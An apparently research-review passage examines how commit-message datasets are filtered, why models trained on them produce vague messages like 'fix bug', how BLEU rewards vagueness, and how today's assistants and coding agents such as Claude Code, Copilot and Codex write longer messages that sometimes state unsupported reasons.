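Filters that keep only English messages remove few commits. Schall and colleagues used a language detector and dropped messages it rated less than 50% likely to be English. Eliseeva and colleagues dropped messages with any character outside the basic English character set, which also excludes English messages that contain an emoji or an accented name.

Whether a dataset keeps repeated messages depends on how its builders define a duplicate. Schall and colleagues removed commits with the same diff, so two different edits could both keep the message "Fix the bug that we found last week". Eliseeva and colleagues grouped commits that shared either a diff or a message and kept one from each group, so a message can appear only once in their dataset.

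Finally, builders edit the messages they keep. Schall and colleagues replaced issue numbers, web addresses and version numbers with placeholders, and did the same for full names and email addresses to protect privacy. Because names often followed phrases such as "Thanks to" or "Contributed by", they deleted every line with such a phrase. A model trained on the edited messages can learn where an issue number belongs but not which number to use, and its training data contains few lines that thank anyone.

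Replacing references to issues and pull requests with placeholders is the mildest treatment. Eliseeva and colleagues deleted these references from messages, and Muennighoff and colleagues dropped from their stricter dataset every commit whose message contained a "#". All three choices conflict with Tian and colleagues' view that a link can explain why a change was made.

### The case for keeping more

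Eliseeva and colleagues object that strict filters make datasets less like what developers actually write. Of the nine earlier datasets they checked, six kept only the first sentence of each message, five required a certain structure, and six limited the length. Jiang and colleagues had cut 1.8 million commits to 75,000 by limiting messages to 30 tokens and diffs to 100.

The CommitChronicle dataset keeps 10.7 million (39%) of 27.4 million commits from about 12,400 established repositories. It doesn't require messages to follow a verb-object pattern, and it includes messages longer than one sentence. It also records the author and date of each commit so that a model can use a developer's earlier messages. On average, 67% of each developer's history remains after filtering.

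To test whether filtering matters, they compared commits that passed three common filters (one sentence, verb and object, diff of at most 100 tokens) with commits that failed all three. Only 5% of their test commits passed all three. The models received the first quarter of each message and had to complete it. The researchers then scored how closely the words matched the developer's, and the best model on ordinary commits got these results:

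| Test commits | Word-overlap score |
|---|---|
| Passed all three filters | 23.5 |
| Random selection | 18.3 |
| Failed all three filters | 6.2 |

A benchmark made only of filtered commits would therefore make this model look better than it is. The gap between 23.5 and 18.3 is better evidence of this than the drop to 6.2, which probably exaggerates the problem. The models could write at most 15 tokens, so they had little chance of matching the messages in the last group, which all had more than one sentence.

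I find CommitChronicle's claim to represent real commits only half convincing.

Eliseeva and colleagues' dataset preserves the variety of what developers write, but researchers can't use it to measure how often developers write messages like "fix bug", because removing repeated messages cut 4.6 million commits. Eliseeva and colleagues also concede that, with more varied messages, the dataset may need further filtering for quality.

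### What builders of code models keep

Muennighoff and colleagues published the filters for two datasets meant for models that write code. The larger, CommitPack, has 57.7 million single-file commits from before the end of 2016. Its filters remove commits whose message is shorter than five characters or exactly matches a listed phrase, such as "update readme.md", "initial commit" or "can't you see i'm updating the time?". The message "Fix bug" passes both filters because it has seven characters and isn't on the list.

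The smaller dataset, CommitPackFT, has about 700,000 commits, or 1.2% of CommitPack. Its filters test only the subject line, which must have at least five words, start with a capital letter and open with one of a few hundred approved words, such as "Add" or "Verify". They also reject subjects that contain the file's name, a web address or phrases such as "work in progress". The average subject grew from 5.7 words to 6.9, which Muennighoff and colleagues take as a sign that the messages are more informative. This is weak evidence, because a five-word minimum would raise the average regardless of their content.

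They fine-tuned a code model, StarCoder, on 5,000 of these commits and 8,587 samples of chat. They also tried a much smaller set of 1,178 samples, hand-picked for quality. The model trained on this set did slightly worse on three Python tasks, averaging 34.2% against 37.2%. Because the two sets differ so much in size, it is impossible to tell whether the careful selection helped.

StarCoder's pretraining data included parts of CommitPack, with each commit ordered as old code, message, new code. A left-to-right model has to predict the message before the new code appears, so a generic message like "Fix bug" is a fairly safe guess.

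*Seed-Coder* (2025), a ByteDance report on code models, describes a much larger collection of 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories. Each repository needed at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. The model received the commit message, the project's README, its directory structure and five relevant files, and had to predict the edit. The report's description of this data mentions removing duplicates and "preprocessing", but gives no rule for the messages. Faragó and colleagues' results suggest that popular repositories don't guarantee good messages.

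Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) adapted CommitPack's filters in *Themis* to collect data for reward models, which score code so that developers can train other models to write better code. They require messages to have more than ten characters and ban more phrases, including "wip", "stuff" and "fixing". Those three are too short to pass anyway, but "Fix the bug", with 11 characters, gets through. That message may even be useful for this purpose, because they searched messages for phrases that indicate what kind of improvement a commit makes, and "fix bug" is one of their phrases for correctness.

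Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published any commit filters for their current models. Outsiders can't tell whether those companies remove vague messages or how many commits they train on.

### Eight messages put to the test

The eight messages in the table are invented, except for "prepare version 2.8.1". Suppose each accompanies a short edit to one Python file by a human developer. CommitPack would keep all eight. The table shows how the stricter rules of CommitBench and CommitPackFT would treat them.

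| Message | Useful to a reader? | CommitBench | CommitPackFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fix bug" | no | dropped: too short | dropped: too short |
| "Update client.py" | no | dropped: too short | dropped: too short, names the file |
| "Stop charging customers twice" | yes | dropped: too short | dropped: four words |
| "prepare version 2.8.1" | yes, for a routine change | dropped: trivial pattern | dropped: three words, no capital |
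| "add a timeout so a slow bank cannot freeze the checkout" | yes | kept | dropped: no capital |
| "Improve the payment client to make the system more reliable" | no | kept | kept |
| "Wait 95 seconds for the payment provider", with the full explanation from the payment example | yes | kept, without the issue number and the reporter's name | dropped: "wait" is not an approved word |
| "Return zero for empty carts in the discount code", then "Thanks to Priya Nair for showing that totals went negative" | yes | kept, but without the second line, which holds the reason | kept |

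Both sets of rules remove short, useless messages, but they also remove "Stop charging customers twice", which gives a maintainer more information in four words than the sentence about reliability does in ten. The reliability sentence passes every test, while CommitPackFT's rules reject the full account of the double charges because of one verb.

### Filters that try to judge content

A few builders have added a model that classifies messages by their content. In *Context-Encoded Code Change Representation for Automated Commit Message Generation*, Vu, Do and Vo (2023) used Tian and colleagues' classifier as the last filter on commits from 160 popular Java projects, and kept 31,517 commits. But they had already cut each message to its first sentence and removed issue numbers and links. If a developer gave the reason for a change in the second sentence or in a linked issue, the shortened message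 would probably fail the classifier, though the original would have passed.

Jia and colleagues compared each commit message with its diff. They used a small language model to measure how similar the two were in meaning, and kept messages that scored above a threshold. They then used a larger model to grade the other 26,185 from 0 to 10 for accuracy, specificity, conciseness and completeness, and kept only those that scored above 6. This last stage removed 9,271 commits, about a third of those graded.

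The grading instructions tell the model to mark down vague messages, so it might well reject the sentence about reliability if that sentence reached it. But nearly three quarters of the messages were never graded, and a message that only repeats the diff would probably score high on similarity. The grader also cannot verify the reasons a message gives, because it is given only the message and the diff. In a case like the payment fix, it cannot tell a true explanation from a plausible invention.

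## Whether models trained on commits copy their vagueness

No published filter removes every vague message, so models that train on commits learn partly from messages like "fix bug". Small models trained to imitate developers write vague messages, and they use stock phrases far more often than the developers did. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from vague training messages, because a model that makes poor use of the diff would use stock phrases anyway.

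### Why the most probable message is often a vague one

Jiang, Armaly and McMillan (2017), in *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation*, built one of the first neural networks that write commit messages. They trained it toward a goal that most later systems share:

$$\max_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i;\theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is a diff, $y_i$ is the message its developer wrote, $N$ is the number of such pairs, and $\theta$ is the set of internal numbers that training adjusts. Training aims to make the developers' messages as probable as possible. The formula does not measure usefulness, so if a developer wrote "fix bug", that counts as the right answer for that diff.

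Suppose 1,000 developers make similar repairs. Three hundred write "fix bug", and the other 700 each write a different, specific sentence, such as "Stop the cart from crashing when a coupon has expired". Suppose also that the model can't tell from a diff which of the 700 sentences fits it. It then does best under the formula by matching the frequencies, giving "fix bug" a probability of 30% and each specific sentence 0.1%.

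A developer is then more likely to write a specific message than "fix bug", but "fix bug" is 300 times as probable as any one specific message. A program that always outputs the most probable message will write "fix bug" every time, although only 30% of the developers did. Real generators build a message one token at a time and only approximate the search for the most probable one. The newer models that Schall and colleagues tested, for example, kept the five highest-scoring partial messages at each step.

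The program could instead pick messages at random in proportion to their probabilities. It would then write "fix bug", which is vague but true, only 30% of the time. When it chose a specific sentence, however, that sentence would be wrong in 699 cases out of 700.

All this assumes that the diff doesn't help. If the diff adds a check for expired coupons, a capable model can move most of the 70% to the coupon sentence, making it much more likely than "fix bug". Better models should therefore write fewer vague summaries of What changed. The same may not be true of the Why, because the diff often doesn't contain it, as with the payment provider's 90 seconds.

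### The first learned generators

Jiang and colleagues trained their model on 26,000 commits from popular Java projects. The model was a type of network then used to translate between human languages, and it treated the diff as a sentence in a foreign language. They applied the verb-object rule because many of the messages they collected were "gibberish", which the model might otherwise have reproduced.

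They also trained a version without this rule, and it did imitate uninformative messages. Some developers had written only strings such as "7807cb6 ca7a229" as their commit messages. For a change whose author had written "Run only on jdk7 for the moment", the model produced "Dd38b1cc2 92007d1d7", which Jiang and colleagues trace to similar messages in the training data.

On ordinary messages, though, the version trained on unfiltered commits did slightly better. It scored 32.81 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the developer's message on a scale from 0 to 100, while the filtered version scored 31.92 on the same test. The unfiltered version had also trained on 2.5 times as many commits, so the extra data may have made up for the poorer messages.

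Twenty people, most of them professional programmers, then rated how similar the filtered model's messages were to the developers', from 0 (nothing in common) to 7 (identical in meaning). The two most common scores were 0, given to 248 of the 983 messages, and 7, given to 234.

In *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation* (2018), Liu, Xia and colleagues investigated why some messages generated by a neural machine translation model were good. They judged 71 of 200 messages to be good, and for 70 of those they found a nearly identical message in the training data, attached to a similar diff.

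Liu and colleagues also found that about 16% of the benchmark's messages were noise. A single bot had written most of these, all in the form "ignore update" plus a file name. The rest, about 3% of the benchmark, were trivial human messages such as "update changelog". They removed both kinds, retrained the model, and compared it with a simple program of their own, which finds the training diff most similar to the new one and reuses its message unchanged.

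| Method | BLEU on the original benchmark | BLEU on the cleaned benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang's translation model | 31.92 | 14.19 |
| Copying the message of the most similar diff | 38.55 | 16.42 |

The copying program needs no training and finished the original test in 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Jiang's model took 38 hours to train on a graphics card. The program can only repeat existing messages, so its higher scores suggest that Jiang's model was doing little more than that.

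In a test on 200 cleaned commits, human raters preferred the model's message to the copied one for only 30, and these exceptions support the same conclusion. For 20 of them, both messages were poor, and the model had only chosen the right verb. For another nine, the model's message matched a training message apart from capital letters. In the last case, the model wrote a message that wasn't in the training data, "Prepare release HikariCP-1.3.9", but the release was 1.3.8.

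The fall from 31.92 to 14.19 is only limited evidence about vagueness. Liu and colleagues cleaned the test data as well as the training data, which removed the easiest test examples, and they acknowledge that the smaller training set may also have lowered the score. *A Sketch-Based Neural Model for Generating Commit Messages from Diffs* (Pavel and Rebedea, 2021) reports that 80% of the removed examples were changes to ".gitrepo" files, the kind of file the bot updated, so the cleaning removed mostly one bot's boilerplate and few human messages like "fix bug".

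Pavel and Rebedea also call Jiang's network a weak example of its type, and they built a translation model that performed about as well as the copying program. But another study supports the finding about recall. Van Hal, Post and Wendel (2019), in *Generating Commit Messages from Git Diffs*, reproduced Jiang's results, found that the score dropped sharply after stricter preprocessing, and concluded that such models do well by memorizing certain constructions.

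### Nine messages in ten from four patterns

A model that recalls messages could still recall good ones. Dong, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation*, looked at what the generators actually wrote. They trained and tested five of them, including Jiang's, on a dataset of about 90,000 Java commits and searched the output for frequent phrasings. Four patterns covered nearly everything:

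- "Add ...", sometimes "Add missing ..."
- "Remove unused ..." or "Remove unnecessary ..."
- "Fix ..."
- "Don't ..." or "Do not ..."

Developers' messages for the same changes fit one of these patterns 47% of the time, compared with 86% to 90% for the generators' messages, which averaged fewer than five tokens. "Fix" messages made up 24% of the developers' messages and about half of the generators'. As expected from the "fix bug" example, the generators exaggerated the pattern by using a common phrasing in place of many rare ones.

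In one case, a developer changed a program to trim the spaces from the ends of a script before compiling it, and said so in the commit message. All five generators wrote a "Fix" message that was too general to be useful.

A message can fit one of the patterns and still be specific. "Add missing null check to shouldBackup method" fits the first, for example, while the vague "minor changes" fits none of them. But the very short messages that Dong and colleagues describe have little room for detail.

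Dong and colleagues also tested how much the generators relied on the code. Each line in a diff starts with a plus sign, a minus sign or a space, depending on whether the commit added it, removed it or left it alone. The researchers replaced every token of code with its line's mark and retrained the generators on the resulting strings of pluses, minuses and spaces. The best generator's BLEU score fell only from 17.48 to 15.42, and it still beat two of the other generators trained on the full code.

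A model can guess a commit message quite well from the diff's plus and minus marks alone. When a commit only added lines, 39% of developers' messages fit the "Add" pattern, compared with 60% of generated messages and 81% of messages generated from only the marks. The models seem to have detected that something was added or removed, but not what it was. That would produce generic messages even if every message in the training data had been written carefully.

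Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether models copy the habits in their training data. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the commits that had pattern messages with other commits, keeping the training set the same size. The more of these commits they replaced, the fewer pattern messages the models wrote.

This is good evidence that the frequency of a phrasing in the training data affects its frequency in the output. It doesn't show that the new messages were more informative. BLEU scores barely changed on commits whose original messages used none of the patterns, and fell overall. Dong and colleagues conclude that messages outside the patterns are inherently hard to learn. The replacement commits were probably repeats of ones already in the training set, in which case the models also had nothing new to learn from them. Each message came with its own diff, so the experiment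 changed the training code as well as the wording.

### How BLEU rewards a vague message

Researchers usually choose between generators by their BLEU scores. BLEU counts how many of the words in a generated message also occur in the reference message, the one the developer wrote. It then does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the results:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N} \log p_n\right)$$

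In this formula, $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference, and $N$ is the longest run counted, normally four. $BP$ is a penalty for output shorter than the reference, and otherwise equals 1. Researchers multiply the result by 100.

Schall and colleagues give an example in which a developer corrected one line of Java that handles a buffer, a temporary store of data. The line marked the current reading position instead of returning to the one marked earlier. The developer's commit message was "modify the testcase". The researchers gave the diff to two copies of the same model, which they had trained on different datasets. One wrote "modify the codec", and the other wrote "Correctly reset the reader index in PlainTextMessageCodec."

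A three-word message has no runs of four words, so this calculation stops at two:

| Generated message | Single words shared | Pairs shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "modify the codec" | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | √(2/3 × 1/2) × 100 = 58 |
| "Correctly reset the reader index in PlainTextMessageCodec." | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The message that describes the fix scores 0 because the only word it shares with the poor reference is "the". A nonsensical message such as "Modify the banana" would also score 58.

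BLEU favors vague messages when many of the references are vague, because vague references resemble one another much more than specific ones do. If the reference is "Wait 95 seconds for the payment provider", then "fix bug" scores zero. But in the example of the 1,000 developers, a generator that always writes "fix bug" matches the reference exactly 30% of the time, and one that always writes the coupon sentence matches it 0.1% of the time. Choosing the generator with the higher score therefore means choosing the uninformative one.

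Human judges don't always agree with these scores. *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models with COME, a generator fine-tuned on commits. On MCMD, a large benchmark, COME scored 25.07 on BLEU and the best chat models about 18. But when three people rated messages for 100 commits without knowing where the messages came from, they scored the chat models significantly higher. Half of those commits came from newer data, on which COME had a smaller advantage or none, so the ratings and the BLEU scores weren't based on quite the same material.

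### The same model on four datasets

In the buffer example, one copy of the model was trained on MCMD and the other on CommitBench. MCMD has no minimum message length, and Schall and colleagues noticed that many of its human-written messages were short and vague. They write that models trained on it tend to "inherit these characteristics".

They also trained six generators on each of four datasets and ran the C-Good classifier on the output. The table shows the scores of CodeTrans, a model with 220 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) that had already been trained on source code. It also shows how C-Good classified the output of Liu's copying program.

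| Dataset for training and testing | Copied human messages that C-Good accepts | CodeTrans messages that C-Good accepts | Similarity of CodeTrans messages to one another | CodeTrans BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang's benchmark | 42% | 36% | 53.9 | 31.4 |
| Liu's cleaned version | 44% | 38% | 46.8 | 17.2 |
| MCMD | 54% | 57% | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| CommitBench | 64% | 63% | 38.2 | 5.3 |

The copied messages are real messages from the training data, so their C-Good scores show roughly how the text that each model learned from would score. CodeTrans scores within six percentage points of them on every dataset, as one would expect if it had learned to write messages of the same quality as those in its training data. BLEU ranks the four datasets in exactly the opposite order from C-Good.

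The similarity column gives Self-BLEU, which measures how much each generated message overlaps with the others, so lower figures mean more varied messages. CodeTrans's messages were most varied after training on CommitBench, while those from Jiang's older model were least varied. The older model's Self-BLEU was 55.5 on its own benchmark and 87.8 on CommitBench, where it produced much the same few messages repeatedly. T5-small, a model of about the same size, scored 42.3 on CommitBench, so more varied data evidently helps only if the model can make use of it.

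C-Good's figures also need some caution, because the classifier never sees the diff and so can't detect false explanations. On CommitBench, T5-small had the highest C-Good acceptance rate, 74%, and the lowest BLEU score, 2.1. When Schall and colleagues tested it on repositories that it hadn't trained on, C-Good acceptance rose to 81%, while BLEU fell to 1.4. The model probably wrote sentences that only sounded like explanations, since it is unlikely to have explained unfamiliar projects better than familiar ones.

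### What the comparison isolates

Each row of the table uses the same model, so the differences must come from the data, though not necessarily from the quality of the messages. CommitBench excludes messages under eight tokens, and longer messages have more room to give a reason. It draws on 72,000 repositories, while MCMD draws on 500. It includes Ruby, Go and PHP, which MCMD lacks, and leaves out C# and C++. Schall and colleagues also tested each model on its own dataset, so the models had to describe different changes. Training was expensive, so they ran each experiment only once.

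The buffer example avoids some of these problems because both models were trained only on Java and received the same diff. But it is a single example, which Schall and colleagues chose as an illustration.

Jiang's benchmark and Liu's cleaned version allow a fairer comparison, because they contain the same projects and language and differ only in the 16% of commits that Liu and colleagues removed. After the cleaning, the share of messages that C-Good accepted was two or three percentage points higher for all six generators.

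Even this small gain may have nothing to do with training. The removed commits had also been part of the test, and the generators probably produced messages such as "update changelog" for them. If C-Good had rejected all of those messages, dropping the commits from the test would by itself have raised CodeTrans from 36% to 43% (36.1 divided by 0.84), more than the actual rise to 38%.

### Experiments that change the text alone

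A cleaner test would train two models on the same diffs with different messages, then compare them on the same new commits. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for commit messages. The closest studies cover other kinds of text that developers write about code.

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* comes closest to testing this. The 2025 study paired each of 20,000 code review comments with a reworded version. The researchers trained a model on the original comments and again on the reworded ones, with the same code changes each time. The model trained on reworded comments got a higher BLEU score, which shows that wording alone can change what a model learns. But each version of the model seems to have been scored against its own kind of comment, and the reworded comments may be more uniform and so easier to predict.

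*Evaluating the Impact of Data Cleaning* (2025) tested BART, an older language model, on writing pull request descriptions. Human judges found its descriptions more relevant, clearer and more descriptive after it had trained on cleaned data. Human judgment is better evidence here than BLEU. But cleaning removes whole examples, so it changes which pull requests the model learns from as well as how their descriptions read.

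Cleaning may not be enough if the text depends on information missing from the model's input. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros (2026) found that a widely used dataset paired some code changes with comments that a model could not reliably produce from the change. Commits have the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that 180 of the 3,000 commits in Jiang's test data had messages containing a word that appeared in neither the diff nor the training data. That count misses reasons that developers explained in common words. Replacing "fix bug" with a detailed explanation would not help a model much if the facts in it came from a phone call with the payment provider. It might even teach the model to make up such facts.

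A recent attempt to fine-tune a larger model shows how habits can carry over from training data. In *CommitLLM*, Haque, Patel and Raychura (2026) trained Mistral-7B, a chat model with about seven billion parameters, on 9,600 commits from CommitPackFT. After training, its average message was still 113 characters long, down from 155, so they limited its output to 20 tokens and trimmed the result with ordinary code. One of the resulting messages was "2014-06-17: Fix bug". They say that messages starting with a date also appear in the training data, and their format check counts this one as well formed. The token limit may also have encouraged such messages, and they tested only 50 commits.

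Models trained on human commits don't necessarily write vague messages. For *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers wanted a mix of good and bad generated messages. Most of the messages from large language models were too good at describing what changed, so the researchers told the models to write poor ones for a fifth of the samples.

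## What assistants and coding agents write now

The generators that Dong and colleagues tested wrote fewer than five tokens per message. Today's models usually write more than a person would, and developers use them in two ways. An *assistant* drafts a message when the developer clicks a button, typically from the diff. A *coding agent* carries out a whole task, from reading and editing the project's files to running the tests and committing the result. It can write the message from the developer's request and the bug report as well as the diff.

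Assistants can now write commit messages to replace defaults such as "Update client.py". In October 2025, GitHub (2025) made generated commit messages on its website available on every plan of Copilot, its AI product, though individual users can opt out. Developers also have assistants write pull request descriptions. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026), a study of open-source projects whose developers mention using Copilot, found 30 pull requests and nine commits that Copilot had helped to create. One of the pull requests contained 30 commits, and its developer explained that there were so many changes that Copilot could write the description.

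### Seven times as long

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) compared human and agent commits, 7.8 million in total, from 1,226 GitHub repositories. Every repository had at least 100 stars, was created before April 2020 and stayed active throughout, so the results describe established projects. They identified most agents by their account names, and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, by the trailer "Co-Authored-By: Claude". They removed bot commits and counted all remaining commits as human.

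In 461 repositories with enough commits from both Claude Code and people, the typical repository's median message length was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. The full message for the payment fix, which explains a fairly subtle bug, has 41 words without its trailers, so a typical Claude Code message is nearly twice as long.

Pooling all the commits gives slightly different figures, because repositories with many commits then count for more:

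| Author | Period | Commits | Median words | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | March 2020 to June 2021 | 2,504,139 | 7 | 16 |
| People | September 2023 to December 2024 | 2,509,950 | 8 | 16 |
| People | June 2025 to August 2026 | 2,654,096 | 9 | 21 |
| Copilot's agent | same | 27,179 | 14 | 26 |
| Cursor | same | 1,160 | 36 | 41 |
| Google Jules | same | 313 | 56 | 36 |
| Devin | same | 75 | 60 | 47 |
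| Claude Code | same | 141,034 | 65 | 60 |

OpenAI's agent, Codex, is missing because the researchers' rules could not identify its commits.

People's messages have also grown, from 7 words to 9. Some of that growth may come from assistants, since a commit counts as "human" here if it has no recognized sign of AI. But messages had already reached 8 words by 2024, before coding agents were common.

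Length accounts for most of the difference between Claude Code's messages and people's. Horikawa and colleagues removed the agents' signatures and trained programs to tell agent commits from human ones. They measured AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random agent commit above a random human one, so 0.5 would be guessing. A program that used the words in the message and diff reached 0.860 for Claude Code. When the researchers compared only commits with messages and changes of similar size, from the same repository and month, the AUC fell to 0.600. Long messages by people and by Claude Code evidently use much the same vocabulary.

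### What the C-Good classifier makes of them

Two studies have applied Tian and colleagues' classifier, C-Good, to commits by agents. Both used data up to August 2025 from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) classified the commits in about 33,500 pull requests and sorted them by task. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) covered only pull requests about security, of which there were 675, with 2,823 commit messages. C-Good rated 70.4% of those messages good.

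| Agent | Average over all tasks | New features | Bug fixes | Documentation | Security-related messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 68% | 70% | 75% | 85% | 69% of 271 |
| Cursor | 63% | 52% | 48% | 72% | 68% of 140 |
| Devin | 57% | 57% | 53% | 74% | 79% of 910 |
| Copilot | 41% | 34% | 38% | 50% | 71% of 1,275 |
| OpenAI Codex | 32% | 19% | 22% | 65% | 31% of 227 |

The averages give each kind of task the same weight, however rare it is. Claude Code's average includes a perfect score for performance improvements based on three pull requests. Codex did well on documentation, but two thirds of its pull requests added features or fixed bugs, and only about one in five messages for those passed.

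For comparison, C-Good accepted 54% of the human messages from MCMD and 64% of those from CommitBench. Claude Code's rate is a little above both figures, and Codex's is well below them. The comparison is loose because neither study of agents classified human commits from the same repositories.

The two studies report similar rates for Claude Code and Codex but different rates for Copilot, 41% and 71%. This gap is unexplained, so Copilot's rate is the least certain in the table. Security fixes may be easier to justify, because naming the vulnerability already gives a reason for the change, but that should have helped Codex too.

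Project maintainers don't seem to mind poor messages much. Codex had the lowest message quality in Rahman and colleagues' study and the highest share of merged pull requests, 83% on average. Among the security messages, 58% of the poor ones belonged to merged pull requests, compared with 46% of the good ones. This difference doesn't mean that good messages put reviewers off, because Codex wrote many of the poor ones and maintainers merged most of its security work regardless of message quality.

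### Whether the classifier is fair to long messages

C-Good was trained on commit messages that people wrote for five Java projects, so it might do badly on a 73-word message that an agent wrote for a Python project.

To check C-Good's accuracy, Rabbi and colleagues had one person label 339 of the agents' messages by hand. The classifier agreed with that person on 93.2% of them. The reported percentages are consistent with the person finding 108 poor messages, of which C-Good caught 91 and missed 17, and with C-Good wrongly rejecting six good ones. The classifier was therefore slightly too generous, but not enough to change the overall findings.

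This is surprisingly good for a classifier that was right only 75.9% of the time on messages like those it was trained on. Agents may state their reasons more explicitly, which would make the decision easier for both the classifier and the reader. The check relied on one reader and covered only security work, but it is still decent evidence that C-Good can recognize a stated reason in an agent's message.

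The 70.4% is best read as the share of messages that appear to give a reason. The reader, like C-Good, only checked whether each message included both What and Why, not whether the reason was true or worth stating. A sentence such as "Improve the payment client to make the system more reliable" has a phrase where a reason belongs, and a longer message has more room for such phrases.

### Agents and developers compared

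Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared messages with their diffs in 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people. They had a small model trained on commits write a message for each diff, then measured how close the actual message was to it in meaning. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, also rated the messages out of 10, with a median of 4 for agents and 2 for people.

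Both measures probably favor the agents. The small model saw only the diff, so an actual message scores well if it describes what changed and may lose points if it gives a reason that came from outside the code. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that a language model may also prefer text written by language models. Even so, the median score was low, at 4 out of 10.

People's pull request descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to the underlying commit messages than agents' descriptions were, with a median similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.86. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single commits well but are weaker at summarizing a whole pull request. The difference is small, though, and a description can also score lower because it explains something the commit messages leave out.

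Human raters have preferred generated messages by a wider margin. For *Contextual Code Retrieval for Commit Message Generation* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers rated messages for 370 commits from Apache projects on a scale from 1 to 5. For each commit, they had the diff, the developer's own message and eight messages from four chat models. Each model wrote one message from the diff alone and another using related code from the repository as well, a method the researchers call C3Gen.

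| Source of the message | Clarity | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3.08 | 2.69 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4.1, diff only | 4.46 | 4.43 | 4.87 |
| GPT-4.1, with related code | 4.22 | 4.50 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek R1, diff only | 3.84 | 3.57 | 4.30 |
| DeepSeek R1, with related code | 3.56 | 3.76 | 4.26 |

Messages by GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 also scored higher than the developers' messages on all three measures. The raters saw the nine messages in random order, but they could probably often guess which one a developer wrote, because it would tend to be terse. They were also testing their own method, although that gave them no obvious motive to rate the developers' messages lower.

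The choice of criteria matters more, because neither completeness nor correctness gave separate credit for the reason behind a change. Completeness meant covering the changes in the diff along with relevant context, and correctness meant matching the code. A developer who wrote "Work around slow banks" for the payment fix would lose points for not mentioning the timeout, and the raters could not have found out that slow banks were the cause. The ratings are good evidence that chat models describe What changed more fully than developers do, but they mostly don't test how well either explains Why.

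### Reasons that are not in the diff

In *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models*, Lopes, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of ChatGPT 108 diffs and asked for a commit message and a justification for each change. Every response contained both What and Why and so met C-Good's standard, but only 83% of the messages were correct.

One of the researchers' examples came from Android, Google's operating system for phones. A developer had replaced a call to deactivate() with a call to close(), and ChatGPT explained that deactivate() was no longer the correct method in the current version of Android. The explanation was plausible, and the researchers found that Android had indeed declared the method outdated, but not until July 2012. The developer had made the change in March 2010, and the original commit message called the old line a "long-lived copy-and-paste bug".

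A maintainer would have needed the same historical research to discover the error. Most people wouldn't do it, since the reason fits the diff and what they know about Android today.

Lopes and colleagues sorted the faults they found into five kinds. The percentages are shares of all 108 messages, and some messages had more than one fault:

- **Missing context** (38 messages, 35%): the message missed the point because it lacked information about the project, such as a bug report.
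- **Truism** (12 messages, 11%): it included a statement that is trivially true.
- **Misread diff** (10 messages, 9%): it overlooked or misunderstood part of the change.
- **Hallucination** (6 messages, 6%): it made too many claims without support, as in the Android example.
- **Literal reading** (3 messages, 3%): it mistook the words in a text file for changes to the code.

Missing context was about six times as common as hallucination. The researchers noticed a slight tendency for missing context and truisms to occur together, as if ChatGPT wrote truisms in place of the missing context. Their example of a truism is the statement that a library upgrade "helps to keep the dependencies of the project up-to-date", which is true of almost every upgrade.

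Like "fix bug", a longer truism is a safe guess because it fits almost any change of its kind. For the payment fix, a model with only the diff might write "Increase the timeout to give slow requests more time to complete". That is correct and grammatical, and it includes a nominal Why, but the maintainer could have worked it out from the old and new timeouts. If the model instead claimed that the provider had published a new limit, the message would be more interesting, but it would send her looking for a document that doesn't exist.

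Truisms and hallucinations both seem to become more common when the model is given less information. For 42 other diffs, Lopes and colleagues left out the markers that show where in a file each change occurs. Only 45% of the resulting messages were correct, while 24% contained truisms and 21% hallucinations. Those diffs came from a different dataset, so the missing markers may not account for the whole drop.

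Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in four models. Human raters scored all of them higher for What than for Why, with averages of 2.59 and 2.20 for the best model, GPT-3.5. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the lack of context from the rest of the repository. That must be part of the explanation, but even a whole repository may not record that a bank is slow. In Xiong and colleagues' ratings, related code made messages somewhat more complete but no more correct. The bug tracker would often be a better source, but according to work cited by Xue and colleagues, 62.9% of commits have no link to an issue.

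The simplest remedy is for the developer to supply the reason. In another of Lopes and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT explained a change to a log message as a way to protect users' privacy. After they told it that the change was for issue 5149 and was meant to reduce the size of the log, it rewrote the commit message to include this information. When Microsoft (2023) introduced generated commit messages in Visual Studio, its program for writing code, it expected the tool to describe the changes and the developer to add why they were made.

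A coding agent may know the reason for a change. If someone asks it to raise the timeout because the provider can take 90 seconds, it only has to repeat that in the message. If the request is just "set the timeout to 95", it has no more information about the reason than an assistant has. These studies of agents don't separate the two cases, so it is unclear how many of the reasons in agents' messages come from the people who gave them the task.

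### New boilerplate

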